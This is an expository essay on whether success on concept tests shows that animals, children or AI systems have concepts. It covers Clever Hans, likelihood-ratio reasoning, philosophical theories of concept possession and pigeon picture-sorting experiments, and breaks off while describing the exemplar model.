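# Whether success on concept tests shows that an agent possesses the concept

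## Why passing a test and having a concept can come apart

A concept lets an agent think of things as belonging to a kind, such as trees, or as having a property, such as being three in number. Philosophers disagree about what more it takes to have one. Nobody can observe a concept directly, so psychologists test whether an animal or child has one. They reward a pigeon for picking out photographs of trees, or ask a child where a girl will look for a toy that somebody moved while she was out of the room. Lately researchers have put similar questions to language models. Much of the evidence that agents other than adult humans have concepts comes from success on such tests, but psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that this success can mislead them.

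### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching a Russian trotting horse named Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a letter chart, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) reported that visitors saw Hans answer questions by tapping his right forefoot and moving his head. When someone asked him for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. For the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28, leaving out 1. He spelled words by tapping the row and place of each letter on the chart, told the time from a watch, gave the date of any day in the year and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe.

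On 12 September 1904, thirteen men signed a report on a horse named Hans. They included a circus manager, who knew the tricks of animal acts, and Carl Stumpf, who directed the Psychological Institute in Berlin. They had set out to learn whether anyone was helping Hans on purpose, and they concluded that nobody was. They said they could also rule out unintentional signs of the familiar kinds, and they called for a serious investigation. They took no position on whether Hans could think, though many readers believed they had.

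Stumpf began the investigation that October, and Pfungst ran the experiments. His basic control was to ask questions whose answers nobody present knew. With number cards, the questioner held up a card so that only the horse could see it. Hans tapped the right number on 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the card, and on 8% of the 49 in which he did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans knew both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the totals.

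So Hans was getting the answers from the people. To find out how, Pfungst put large blinders on him and stood where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly did not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he did.

Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they had in mind, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, and he stopped. They made these movements without knowing it, as Pfungst himself did at first. Once he could make them deliberately, he could get Hans to tap any number he liked. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

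Retellings of the Clever Hans story tend to depart from the original account. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025), which sensibly presents Pfungst's controls as a model for testing AI, says that the 1904 study declared the horse's abilities genuine and that Hans read facial expressions. Pfungst's book supports neither claim. Hans could still answer correctly when the questioner's back was turned, because seeing the questioner's head move was enough.

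### The inference and its missing number

The visitors who went home convinced that Hans could add reasoned that people who can add get these sums right, and Hans got them right too. This inference is hard to avoid but deductively invalid, because an agent without a concept might also pass a test that everyone with the concept passes. Passing can be anything from strong evidence of the concept to no evidence at all, depending on how likely an agent without the concept is to pass, and the visitors' argument leaves out that probability.

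The usual way to bring that number in is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(pass if it has the concept) / P(pass if it lacks it)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an agent has a concept after passing a test are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the pass probability for agents with the concept to that for agents without it. Suppose the prior probability is 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 1. If agents with the concept pass with probability 0.9 and agents without it pass with probability 0.1, the ratio is 9 and a pass raises the probability to 0.9. If agents without the concept also pass with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the probability at 0.5. The result also depends on the prior. If the prior probability that a horse has the concept of a fraction is 0.01, which seems generous, a pass with a ratio of 9 raises it to only about 0.08.

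Pfungst's figures can be put into this formula, though he did not use it. When the questioner knew the answer, a horse that could not do arithmetic scored between 90 and 100% across the series. A horse that could add would hardly have done better, so the ratio was close to 1, and the daily exhibitions gave almost no evidence that the horse could add. When nobody knew the answer, the same horse scored 10% at most. If a horse that could add would pass 90% of the time, a success under those conditions would have had a ratio of about 9 or more.

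Adding questions does not strengthen a test if one trick works on all of them. Suppose an agent without the concept has a one in ten chance of having found such a trick. It then passes at least one time in ten, so a pass is at most ten times as likely from an agent with the concept as from one without it, however many questions the test has. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, answered questions for months in front of thousands of spectators by reading people's unintentional cues.

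Hans had learned what psychologists call a trained discrimination, a learned difference in response to two classes of stimuli, whatever feature of the stimuli produces it. He started tapping when he saw the questioner stoop and stopped when the questioner's head rose. That movement was a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in a test but is not what the concept is about. Machines also use shortcuts. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, described image-recognition networks that relied on texture and so labelled a cat with elephant skin "elephant".

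One common safeguard is the transfer test, which uses items unlike those in training and gives no further reward or correction. For example, a teacher might ask a child who has learned to count apples to count drumbeats, without telling her how she did. Transfer is good evidence only if the shortcut that worked in training doesn't also work on the new items. Hans could solve problems he had never practised by using the same cue as before, because the questioner's head rose as reliably for new sums as for old ones. Von Osten took Hans's success on these new problems as proof that the horse had grasped the meaning of number.

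Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capacity its makers say it measures. Von Osten's exhibitions had very little of it as tests of arithmetic, though they would have been excellent tests of a horse's ability to notice small movements.

### Failing for other reasons

Von Osten explained the failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and played pranks. This was an excuse, but it relied on the reasonable principle that failure counts against an agent only if the test gave it a fair chance to show what it could do. Pfungst allowed for this by alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, so that fatigue or a bad mood would have affected both. Discomfort could not explain the failures with blinders either, because Hans did well in the same blinders whenever the questioner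 stepped into view.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, what an agent does on a test, from competence, the underlying capacity that the test should reveal. Firestone, who credits the distinction to Noam Chomsky, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake but knows how to conjugate the verb. Memory limits can also hide competence, as when people lose track of a long sentence with clauses nested inside clauses even though they know the grammar of every part.

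Babies may drop their favourite toys because they do not expect objects to fall, or because their hands are clumsy. When experimenters showed infants puppet shows, which did not require them to use their hands, the infants stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they do expect unsupported objects to fall. In other cases, the agent still fails after the test is adapted to its limitations. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone thinks that after such an accommodation one may more safely conclude that the competence is missing.

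An animal that has a concept may also fail a test because of its motivation or the test's format. In the mirror test, an experimenter paints an odourless mark on the forehead of an anaesthetised animal and later watches whether the animal investigates the mark in front of a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) notes that gorillas may fail because they treat eye contact as a threat, and that the test assumes an animal cares about its appearance. Dogs also fail, but they spend less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs, which suggests that they recognise themselves by smell. Dogs also did badly on a test in which an experimenter hid a reward in a container and moved it out of sight. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) reports that the container distracted them, and that later tasks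 suggest dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

A failure also has a likelihood ratio, P(fail if it has the concept) / P(fail if it lacks it). With the pass rates used earlier, this is 0.1/0.9, and a failure lowers the probability that the agent has the concept from 0.5 to 0.1. Suppose instead that the test is so awkward that agents with the concept pass only one time in five. The ratio becomes 0.8/0.9, and a failure lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.47.

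Stumpf seems to have overlooked this. His report of December 1904 treated the failure of such a patient teacher as support for the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals, cannot think in concepts. One horse taught arithmetic in German is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Pfungst was more careful. He wrote that nobody had proved conceptual thought in animals or yet proposed a suitable method for detecting it.

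Firestone complained that people who compared humans with machines had mostly ignored all this, and took any strange error by a machine as proof of a deep difference. For instance, image-recognition networks can misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to see. But a network receives the image file in full detail, while a person gets only the detail that the screen can show and the eye can pick up. In an experiment that Firestone describes, Elsayed and colleagues gave networks a simulated human retina and looked for changes that would still make them mistake a cat for a dog. The changes that worked also made the cat look doglike to people, who called it a dog when they saw it only briefly.

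Researchers can also make a comparison fairer by placing the machine's constraints on people. Networks label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" with great confidence, which no person would do unprompted. But the networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone made people pick from such labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance. In other cases, a fair test needs different materials for people and networks. Ullman and colleagues found that people's ability to recognise an object in a cropped patch drops abruptly once the patch shrinks past a critical size, whereas networks' performance declines gradually. But those patches were selected through experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues used patches chosen using networks, the networks' performance also dropped abruptly.

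One difference between people and networks held up. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. Neither sharper human eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels could explain that. The networks are of an older generation, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but this kind of failure should count as evidence of a real difference. Comparisons can also go wrong by scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

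### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers give it an enormous amount of text and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the values slightly to make the text's actual continuation more probable. The resulting program can continue a document fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so the developers tune it on examples of good answers and on feedback about which of its own answers are better. This stage is called post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, describes it as an increasing focus of efforts to improve the models.

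Researchers then measure the model on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Both kinds of error can occur here. A model receives text as tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. Voudouris and colleagues cite work in which models did much better at sums with large numbers when experimenters grouped the digits from right to left, so part of the apparent weakness in arithmetic came from the format. Conversely, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, says that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity "may be irrelevant or even misleading". A percentage of correct answers also does not measure the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that a system without the concept would do as well. It would be rash to set that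 probability at the success rate of guessing for a system that has read at length about the concepts in the test.

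## What philosophers require for having a concept

The likelihood ratio compares agents that have a concept with agents that lack it, so estimating it requires some view of how they differ. Philosophers agree that when an ordinary adult thinks that the left front tyre of her car needs air, the parts of that thought, such as left, front and tyre, are concepts. Laurence and Margolis (2012), who give this example in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, find very little agreement beyond such cases. The adult can tell tyres from other things, correct herself after mistaking something for a tyre, think about tyres when none are around, draw conclusions about them and discuss them. Philosophers who ask whether a dog or a baby has concepts are mostly asking which of these abilities it would need.

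### Sorting

The least demanding answer is that having the concept of a tyre is just being able to tell tyres from other things reliably. Testing would then be easy, because an agent that passed a long and varied sorting test would have shown everything that having the concept requires.

Harvester ants are a problem for this answer. The biologist E. O. Wilson reported that when a worker meets a nestmate that has been dead for a day or more, she touches the corpse with her antennae, picks it up and carries it to the refuse pile. She does the same with scraps of paper that carry an extract of dead ants, and with almost anything, including a live nestmate, that an experimenter has daubed with oleic acid, a product of decay.

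Worker ants carry away whatever smells of oleic acid. In an ordinary nest that means dead ants, so the workers sort the dead from the living very well. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, accept that the ants recognise dead nestmates but deny that they recognise them as dead, because the acid alone triggers the carrying. People, by contrast, use many signs of death and revise them. Since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, they no longer treat a missing pulse as conclusive.

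Allen and Hauser make the same point about people, using the example of the distributor, a part of a car engine. Someone could learn to pick distributors out of a pile of parts by their shape without knowing what they are for. A person who knows what a distributor does can also recognise one with an unfamiliar shape, or reject a lookalike. So for concepts of this sort, Allen and Hauser require a representation separate from the perceptual features the agent uses to identify the thing. They set aside concepts closer to perception, such as red and square. The sorting account is more plausible for those, since it is hard to say what a person who sorts reds perfectly might still be missing.

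They then proposed an experiment on vervet monkeys in East Africa. Vervet mothers recognise the distress calls of their own infants, and when an infant calls, other females look towards its mother. If an infant died, the experimenters would play a recording of its distress call from a hidden speaker and watch the mother. If she looked towards the speaker as she used to, that would be no evidence for or against her having a concept of death. If she became agitated and searched, she might believe that the infant was nearby, or the call might have startled her because she knew that the infant was dead. To distinguish these two explanations, the experimenters could compare a mother who saw a leopard carry off her infant with a female who knew only that the infant was gone. One would expect the call to startle the mother more.

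Allen and Hauser thought it would be most revealing if the mother did nothing when she heard her dead infant's call. Young infants rarely spend more than an hour or two away from the group, so a mother who thought hers was merely missing would do best to search for it. Her usual response would also have to stop before repeated disappointment could have worn it down. This is a good test because a trained response to the look of a corpse would not help the mother. She learns of the death by seeing it, and has to use what she learned to respond differently to a sound that had always meant a living infant.

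Allen and Hauser admit that, in their thought experiment, a monkey that does nothing may not have heard the call or may have been busy. The obvious control, taking live infants away from their mothers, would raise serious ethical problems.

### Noticing mistakes

A second experiment in the same paper would apply to many more species. The experimenters would give an animal a drug that made it look dead, let its companions react and let it wake up. Later they would drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions reacted the same way every time, they would seem not to distinguish death from its signs. If they grew sceptical of both animals, but still reacted normally when they had seen an animal killed, that would be strong evidence of a concept of death. If they grew sceptical only of the first animal, they might lack the concept, or they might have it and think this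 individual was faking.

Colin Allen later turned the idea into a general criterion in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). He thinks it reasonable to credit an organism with a concept of X if it

- systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs,
- can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and
- can learn to do better as a result.

Allen argued that to notice an error, an animal must compare how a thing seemed to it with something else, so it needs an internal standard that does not depend on what it is perceiving at the time. He meant the three conditions as evidence that an animal has a concept, not as a definition of having one. Similarly, he wrote, blood on a man's socks may be a good reason to think the man is a murderer, though having bloody socks is neither necessary nor sufficient for being one.

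Vervets may meet the criterion. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young vervets sometimes call at the wrong animals but get better with age. The group also gradually stops listening to a monkey that repeatedly gives false alarms. But the young might improve because of how the adults respond to their calls, without noticing a mistake for themselves.

Allen claimed that only an internal representation of this kind can explain error detection, which seems too strong. An ant might pick up a live nestmate daubed with oleic acid, drop it when it struggled, and from then on remove from the nest only things that smelled of the acid and kept still. It would have corrected its sorting by adding a second cue, but it would be no closer to a concept of death. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that the animal had not corrected itself just by adding another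 perceptual cue.

Experiments on uncertainty come close to testing the second condition. Crystal (2019) describes a study in which he and Foote let rats either take a discrimination test or decline it for a smaller but guaranteed reward of three food pellets. The rats declined more often as the discrimination became harder. Their accuracy also fell with difficulty, and it fell further when they had to take the test than when they had chosen to. This suggests that some process in the rat tracks how likely the rat is to be wrong.

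The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics hold that animals could pass such tests by thinking only about the world, not about their own thoughts. For instance, a rat might learn that taking the small reward for declining a test works best when the stimulus is near the border between the two categories. If the same stimulus seems slightly different to the rat from one trial to the next, it will decline when the stimulus seems borderline and accept when it seems clear. It would then also be more accurate on tests it chose than on tests it was forced to take. In any case, declining a hard question is different from discovering afterwards that one got it wrong.

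### Thinking about what is not there

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has a stricter view, on which concepts are abilities to represent things that an agent must be able to use on its own initiative, in new combinations, and without a prompt from its surroundings. She calls creatures that only respond to what they perceive "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments", even if they can make fine distinctions.

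The argument for this condition is that much of what people do with concepts doesn't involve labelling what they see. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, points out that most research on concepts is about categorisation, which is understandable because people in experiments respond to a stimulus. But people also use concepts to work out what to do or what is the case without a stimulus to prompt them. A test of picture labelling doesn't measure this use of concepts.

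Michael Dummett thought that having concepts requires being able to detach one's thinking from one's surroundings, and that animals cannot do this. His example was a man walking home who sees only the road and the houses when the solution to a mathematical problem comes to him. Laurence and Margolis object that Dummett offered no evidence about animals, and they cite experiments with western scrub jays against him. For six days, experimenters shut the jays each morning in one of two compartments, alternating between one with food and one without. Then one evening they gave the birds food and let them hide it in either compartment. The jays hid more in the compartment where there had been no breakfast. They seemed to be preparing for a shortage that nothing around them indicated. In other experiments, scrub jays learned how quickly different foods decay and chose which stores to recover based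 on what they had hidden and how long ago.

On Camp's account, behaviour of this sort is the result to look for. The account does not require language or thoughts in the form of sentences, and Camp credits some animals with concepts.

Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, thinks that Camp has confused having a concept with being able to use it in a certain way. He imagines a creature that uses a concept to identify things in front of it but has too little working memory to keep the concept active once they are gone. He then supposes that a chip increases its memory and the creature can think about those things in their absence. The chip would have added only memory, so it seems that the creature had the concept all along. Camp grants that psychological trauma or a strange chemical reaction might stop a person from recombining concepts she still has.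 Quilty-Dunn asks why the normal design of a species could not also prevent recombination.

Quilty-Dunn holds that a concept is a certain type of symbol in the mind, and that the evidence should concern its format. He looks for representations with separate parts for a thing and for what is true of it, as in the sentence "this is a hammer", and argues that ordinary vision produces them. In one experiment, people who saw the word "hammer" inside an object on a screen were then better at recognising a picture of a hammer in that object. In another, a picture of a hammer helped them recognise the sound of one. There was no such benefit for related words such as "nail". Quilty-Dunn concludes that the visual system had attached the category hammer to that particular object, and not just a shape or a group of associated words.

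This evidence comes mostly from adults, who everyone agrees have concepts. Quilty-Dunn extends the conclusion to infants, fish and even spiders because they show some of the same patterns in tracking or counting small numbers of objects, but that inference is much weaker. The example of the imaginary chip is more persuasive, and shows that an animal might fail every test of thinking about absent things and still have concepts. But success on such a test is just as impressive as before, since an animal that only reacts to cues would be unlikely to stock the right compartment the night before.

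### Recombining and inferring

Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thoughts called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Suppose a girl can think that Rex is hungry and that Milly is asleep. If these thoughts are made of concepts, she can also think that Rex is asleep and that Milly is hungry, whether or not she believes either. If she could not, there would be no reason to divide her thought that Rex is hungry into a part about Rex and a part about hunger. It might be an undivided response to a whining dog at the door.

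The argument for the constraint is that it explains how a limited mind can think so many thoughts. A person with concepts of 20 individuals and 50 properties can combine those 70 concepts into 1,000 simple thoughts. Without such parts, she would have to learn each thought separately. Researchers could therefore test an agent by teaching it some of the combinations and seeing whether it can handle the rest. Baboons keep track of both kinship and rank in their groups, so a baboon that can place one animal in a family and another in the hierarchy should be able to place each of them in both.

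It is less clear how general the recombination has to be. Evans required it only for suitable pairings, so nobody has to be able to think that the number seven is hungry. Camp rejects this restriction, and other philosophers have proposed looser versions. Quilty-Dunn describes a person who tries to apply the concept of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth to Seabiscuit's second-youngest offspring, but loses track every time before finishing the thought. Quilty-Dunn says this person has the concept but lacks the memory to complete the thought. A failure to recombine may therefore be a failure of performance rather than competence.

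Christopher Peacocke's approach, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), is to say what a concept is by saying what a thinker must do to have it. For the concept expressed by "and", the thinker must find three kinds of inference compelling:

- from p and from q, infer p and q
- from p and q, infer p
- from p and q, infer q

She must find them compelling because of their form, and without deriving them from anything else she believes. These patterns are enough to pick out "and". The first makes "p and q" true whenever both parts are true, and the other two make it false whenever either part is false, which covers every case. Someone who used "and" to mean "or" could not follow these patterns without error, since "it is raining" does not follow from "it is raining or it is snowing".

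To test this, an experimenter could give someone premises on unfamiliar subjects and see which conclusions she draws. But someone who had memorised "A and B, therefore A" as a formula could give the same answers, so the condition "because of their form" matters a good deal and is hard to check from her answers. It is also hard to say which inferences a thinker would have to make to have a concept such as tree. Charles Gallistel's criterion that the animal must compute with what it represents is broadly similar, though he proposed it for number.

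Philosophers who think of concepts as mental symbols have a deeper objection, which Quilty-Dunn sets out. They explain the ability to infer as the mind performing operations on its symbols. If they then explained having the symbols by the ability to infer, they would be reasoning in a circle. For example, to infer p from "p and q", a thinker must first have the thought "p and q", which requires the concept "and". Peacocke's defenders can answer that the thought and the inference come together, so neither has to come first. But they must then give up the idea that the symbol explains the inference.

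### Needing language

Donald Davidson's requirements for having a concept exclude every animal except humans. One of his arguments uses an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, and the dog stands barking under the oak. Most people would say the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson replied that having a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but the dog seems to have hardly any beliefs of this kind.

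Laurence and Margolis answer that this shows at most that the dog lacks our concept of a tree. The dog may have its own concept, with connections that suit a dog's life. Botanists know far more about trees than most people do, but nobody concludes that everyone else has no concept of a tree. Similar questions about a concept's connections and about relying on experts come up for language models, which learn from text alone.

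Davidson's better-known argument has three steps. An agent cannot have concepts without beliefs. It cannot have beliefs unless it understands that a belief can be false, which requires the concepts of belief and error. And it cannot have those concepts without language, because the contrast between what is true and what somebody believes arises only when people interpret one another's speech. He used the example of surprise to support the second step. If a man believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none, he realises that his belief was false, and Davidson said that this realisation is a belief about a belief.

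Hans-Johann Glock, who thinks that animals can have simple thoughts without language, rejects the second step. He argues that although a believer must be able to make mistakes, it does not follow that it must have the concept of a mistake. Laurence and Margolis make a similar reply. You can have a pancreas without having the concept of a pancreas, and they see no good reason to treat beliefs differently. Suppose you think your tennis racket is in the car, but you look and don't see it. You can stop believing that it is there and start thinking about where else it might be, without thinking that your earlier belief was false. Surprise might work the same way, as a reaction to a clash between what you believed and what you see.

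Davidson and Allen both treat error as central to having a concept, but Allen requires only that an animal correct its errors, while Davidson requires that it think of them as errors. The racket example suggests that an animal could do the first without the second, and I know of no argument of Davidson's that rules this out.

Experiments seem able to test the third step, that the concept of belief needs language. Some studies have found that infants of 13 and 15 months, who have barely begun to speak, expect people to act on false beliefs. Apes have also passed a false-belief task. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butterfill and Apperly think that infants and apes might pass by tracking which objects a person has registered and where, without representing anything as a belief. So these results count against Davidson only if passing a false-belief test shows that one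 has the concept of a false belief, and whether it does is the kind of question his argument was meant to answer.

Robert Brandom and John McDowell ask for even more. Brandom compares a parrot that squawks "that's red" at red things with a person who says the same. The person knows what follows from a thing's being red, what would count as evidence for it and what it rules out, and can give and ask for reasons. The parrot only responds to red things, as a thermostat responds to temperature. Laurence and Margolis think this requirement is unfair to animals such as the scrub jay, which combines information about place, time and decay before it acts. They also cite Hilary Kornblith's observation that many adults, in some cultures and periods, would never consider debating the reasons for their use of a word, yet surely have concepts. It is also hard to see how infants with no grasp of reasons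 could learn the language that is supposed to give them that grasp.

### Thinking of things as such

Most of the accounts so far tie having a concept to something the agent can do. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor argues that all accounts based on sorting or inferring are wrong. He holds that having the concept of a dog means being able to think about dogs as such, and that the ability to sort dogs or draw conclusions about them is no part of this.

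The words "as such" matter because one can think of the same things in different ways. Fodor illustrates this elsewhere with triangles. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, so a person who sorts figures by their angles will make the same piles as a person who sorts them by their sides. Yet thinking of a figure as three-angled is different from thinking of it as three-sided. With the ants, an experimenter could separate death from oleic acid by daubing a live ant with the acid. But nobody can draw a closed figure with three straight sides and four angles, so no sorting test can distinguish these two thoughts.

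If Fodor is right, a behavioural test provides evidence that an agent has a concept, but never proof. A person sorts dogs correctly partly because she can think about dogs, but also because she can see them, remembers the instructions and wants to cooperate. A different set of causes might have produced the same behaviour. On the sorting account, an agent without the concept cannot, by definition, keep passing a sorting test for long, so the probability of its passing, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, shrinks towards zero. Fodor's definition allows an agent without the concept to pass and an agent with it to fail.

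Test results can still be very strong evidence without being proof. Suppose again that the prior probability is 0.01, and that an animal passes three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. If no shortcut works on more than one test, the ratios multiply to 729, and the probability rises to about 0.88. This is a practical reason to vary the tests, whichever account of concept possession one prefers, apart from pure sorting.

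Fodor's own account may not go far enough for people who share his starting point. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that being able to think about dogs is still an ability, and that concepts are more basic than abilities. A paralysed man has legs but cannot walk, so having legs is not the same as being able to walk. Quilty-Dunn reaches a similar conclusion from pub quizzes, where people often know an answer that they cannot bring to mind. He proposes that having a concept is just having a certain symbol stored in memory. He accepts that the members of a species might then carry symbols that their ancestors used but that none of them can ever retrieve. His view is consistent, but it leaves very little for a behavioural test to detect, and it is hard to see why anyone would say that such a symbol still meant anything to its owner.

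### Facts and words

Laurence and Margolis reviewed ten arguments for drawing a line between what is conceptual and what is not, five about perception in adults and five about animals and infants. They found serious objections to all ten, which drew the line in almost as many different places. Several of the proposed lines would put people on the same side as sheep, jays and bees. Others seem to have little to recommend them except that they exclude animals, which an arbitrary requirement could do just as well. They conclude that we should draw the line where it helps to explain how minds work, and that where this is depends on what psychologists find.

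Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, similarly treats "concept" as a theoretical term that people can define in several ways. He starts with examples, the representations that make up our thoughts when we deliberate, rather than with a definition. He believes we can freely recombine these representations, as Evans required. But if we could not, we would have discovered something about concepts and would not have to conclude that we had none. In the same way, a chemist can point to a sample of a metal and be wrong about its properties.

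Shea says that on a loose definition, the capacity for general-purpose combination might be enough for having concepts, in which case young children, computer systems and perhaps some animals have them. A strict definition would also require working memory, control of attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. When people use concepts, they also draw on specialised systems, such as those for space, movement and feeling, to simulate a situation. Shea thinks the chatbots of the time did not do this, though he is unsure what would count as simulation. For example, a language model might learn from text how similar various colours are, and that may already be a kind of simulation. Whether he is right that people and chatbots differ in this way does not depend on how "concept" is defined.

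Some of the disputes in this section are like that claim, and others would remain if everyone agreed about what the agent can do.

| Dispute | Fact or word? |
|---|---|
| Do ants respond to anything about a corpse except its chemistry? | Fact |
| Can jays prepare for a shortage they do not perceive? | Fact |
| Does correcting a belief require thinking about beliefs? | Fact, about how minds work |
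| Does a dog that knows very little about trees have a concept of a tree? | Mostly word, once we know what the dog can do |
| Is a representation a concept if the creature can use it only on what it perceives? | Mostly word |
| Do inferences make up a concept or result from it? | Partly both, since the answer depends on which theory explains thinking best |

Word choice can still mislead people about the facts. Someone who reads that pigeons have a concept of a tree will expect them to know more about trees than how to pick out photographs of them.

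## How animals sort pictures correctly and what transfer to new items shows

The claim that pigeons have a concept of a tree goes back to experiments that the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues ran at Harvard in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers at the time mostly trained animals on tones and coloured lights, which they could measure and repeat exactly. But animals in the wild deal with things like acorns, which vary in size, shape and colour.

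### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Herrnstein and Donald Loveland projected hundreds of colour slides onto the wall of a pigeon's test chamber. If a slide had a person in it, the pigeon could earn food by pecking a key. If not, pecking did nothing. Some slides showed groups and others only part of a body, and the people varied in distance, posture and clothing. Lea and Wills (2008) report in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations* that the birds reached high accuracy within "just a few" sessions of 80 slides. They add that such discriminations take 5 to 30 sessions in their own laboratory. The birds also responded correctly to slides they had never seen.

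Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, tested 11 pigeons on three more categories: trees, water and one particular woman. The tree experiment used 1,840 slides taken across all four New England seasons, and many of the trees were small, distant or half hidden. Some of the pictures without water showed shiny, smooth or blue things. Cable photographed the woman from time to time for about a year, and the pictures without her included a different woman in her apartment and her husband wearing her scarf.

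After about 75 training sessions, the experimenters began running some sessions with only new slides. They scored each bird by the chance that it pecked faster at a picture containing the target, such as a tree, than at one without it. A bird that couldn't tell the difference would score 0.5, and a perfect bird would score 1. On new pictures the average was about 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, about the same as in training.

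The experimenters also worried that the birds might be using unintended cues, as Clever Hans had, such as a flicker of light or the sound of a switch. So they chose one set of new pictures that they judged easy and another that they judged hard. With the hard pictures, 9 of the 11 birds fell to about chance. Cues from the equipment would have worked equally well for both sets, so nearly all the birds must have been using something in the pictures.

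In *The Pigeon's Concept of Pigeon* (1971), Poole and Lander reported that pigeons could learn to sort pictures by whether they contained a pigeon. Herrnstein and Peter de Villiers reported that pigeons could also sort underwater photographs by whether they contained fish. Neither laboratory pigeons nor their ancestors lived under water, so this result counts against the idea that pigeons can sort only the kinds of thing that evolution has prepared them for. The 1976 result with pictures of one woman also counts against it, since nobody thinks pigeons have an inborn category for one particular woman.

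Herrnstein and his colleagues argued that the pigeons could not be relying on a simple common feature, because the researchers could not find one. Trees in the slides did not have to be green, leafy, woody or upright, and some green, leafy things were not trees. At least three of the four birds in the tree experiment correctly treated a stalk of celery as a non-tree. But the experimenters chose the celery for publication from pictures the birds had sorted correctly. Pigeons might also use common features that people cannot list. A bird could reach 0.85 without sorting every picture correctly, and a few imperfect cues could get it much of the way there.

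### Memory and resemblance

Pigeons can learn to sort pictures into arbitrary groups. William Vaughan and Sharon Greene marked hundreds of slides at random as rewarded or unrewarded, and their pigeons learned which were which. *Visual recognition by pigeons*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, says that the birds still remembered the slides two years later. Psychologists call such a random grouping a pseudoconcept. Pigeons learn pseudoconcepts as fast as real categories or a little more slowly, so success on the training slides is no evidence of a concept. This is why researchers test with new pictures.

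Remembering old pictures can also help a pigeon sort new ones, if it responds to each new picture as it would to the old pictures most like it. Experiments at the University of Iowa suggest that pigeons do some of this. In *Conceptual Behavior in Pigeons*, Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues gave pigeons four keys, one each for cats, flowers, cars and chairs, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. After training on ten pictures of each kind, the birds chose correctly on 81% of the old pictures and 64% of new ones. Birds that had learned only what each kind of thing looks like in general should have done about equally well on both.

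*Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) describes how Bhatt then varied the number of training pictures. All the birds had the same number of training trials a day, but some saw one picture of each category repeatedly while others saw 4 or 12.

| Training pictures per category | Days to learn | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 27% |
| 4 | 11 | 45% |
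| 12 | 22 | 62% |

Birds that learned from one picture learned fastest but did little better than guessing on new pictures. When a bird had more pictures in memory, a new one was more likely to look like something it already knew.

The exemplar model makes this idea exact. An exemplar is a remembered instance, and Chase and Heinemann, in *Exemplar Memory and Discrimination*, set out one theory of how animals use them. In the version that psychologists most often apply to people, a new item calls up every remembered item, and each contributes less the further it is from the new one:

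response strength = sum of exp(−c × distance) over the remembered items

The constant c sets how quickly a memory's influence fades with distance. The animal adds up the contributions from rewarded and unrewarded items separately, and the larger sum tends to determine its response.

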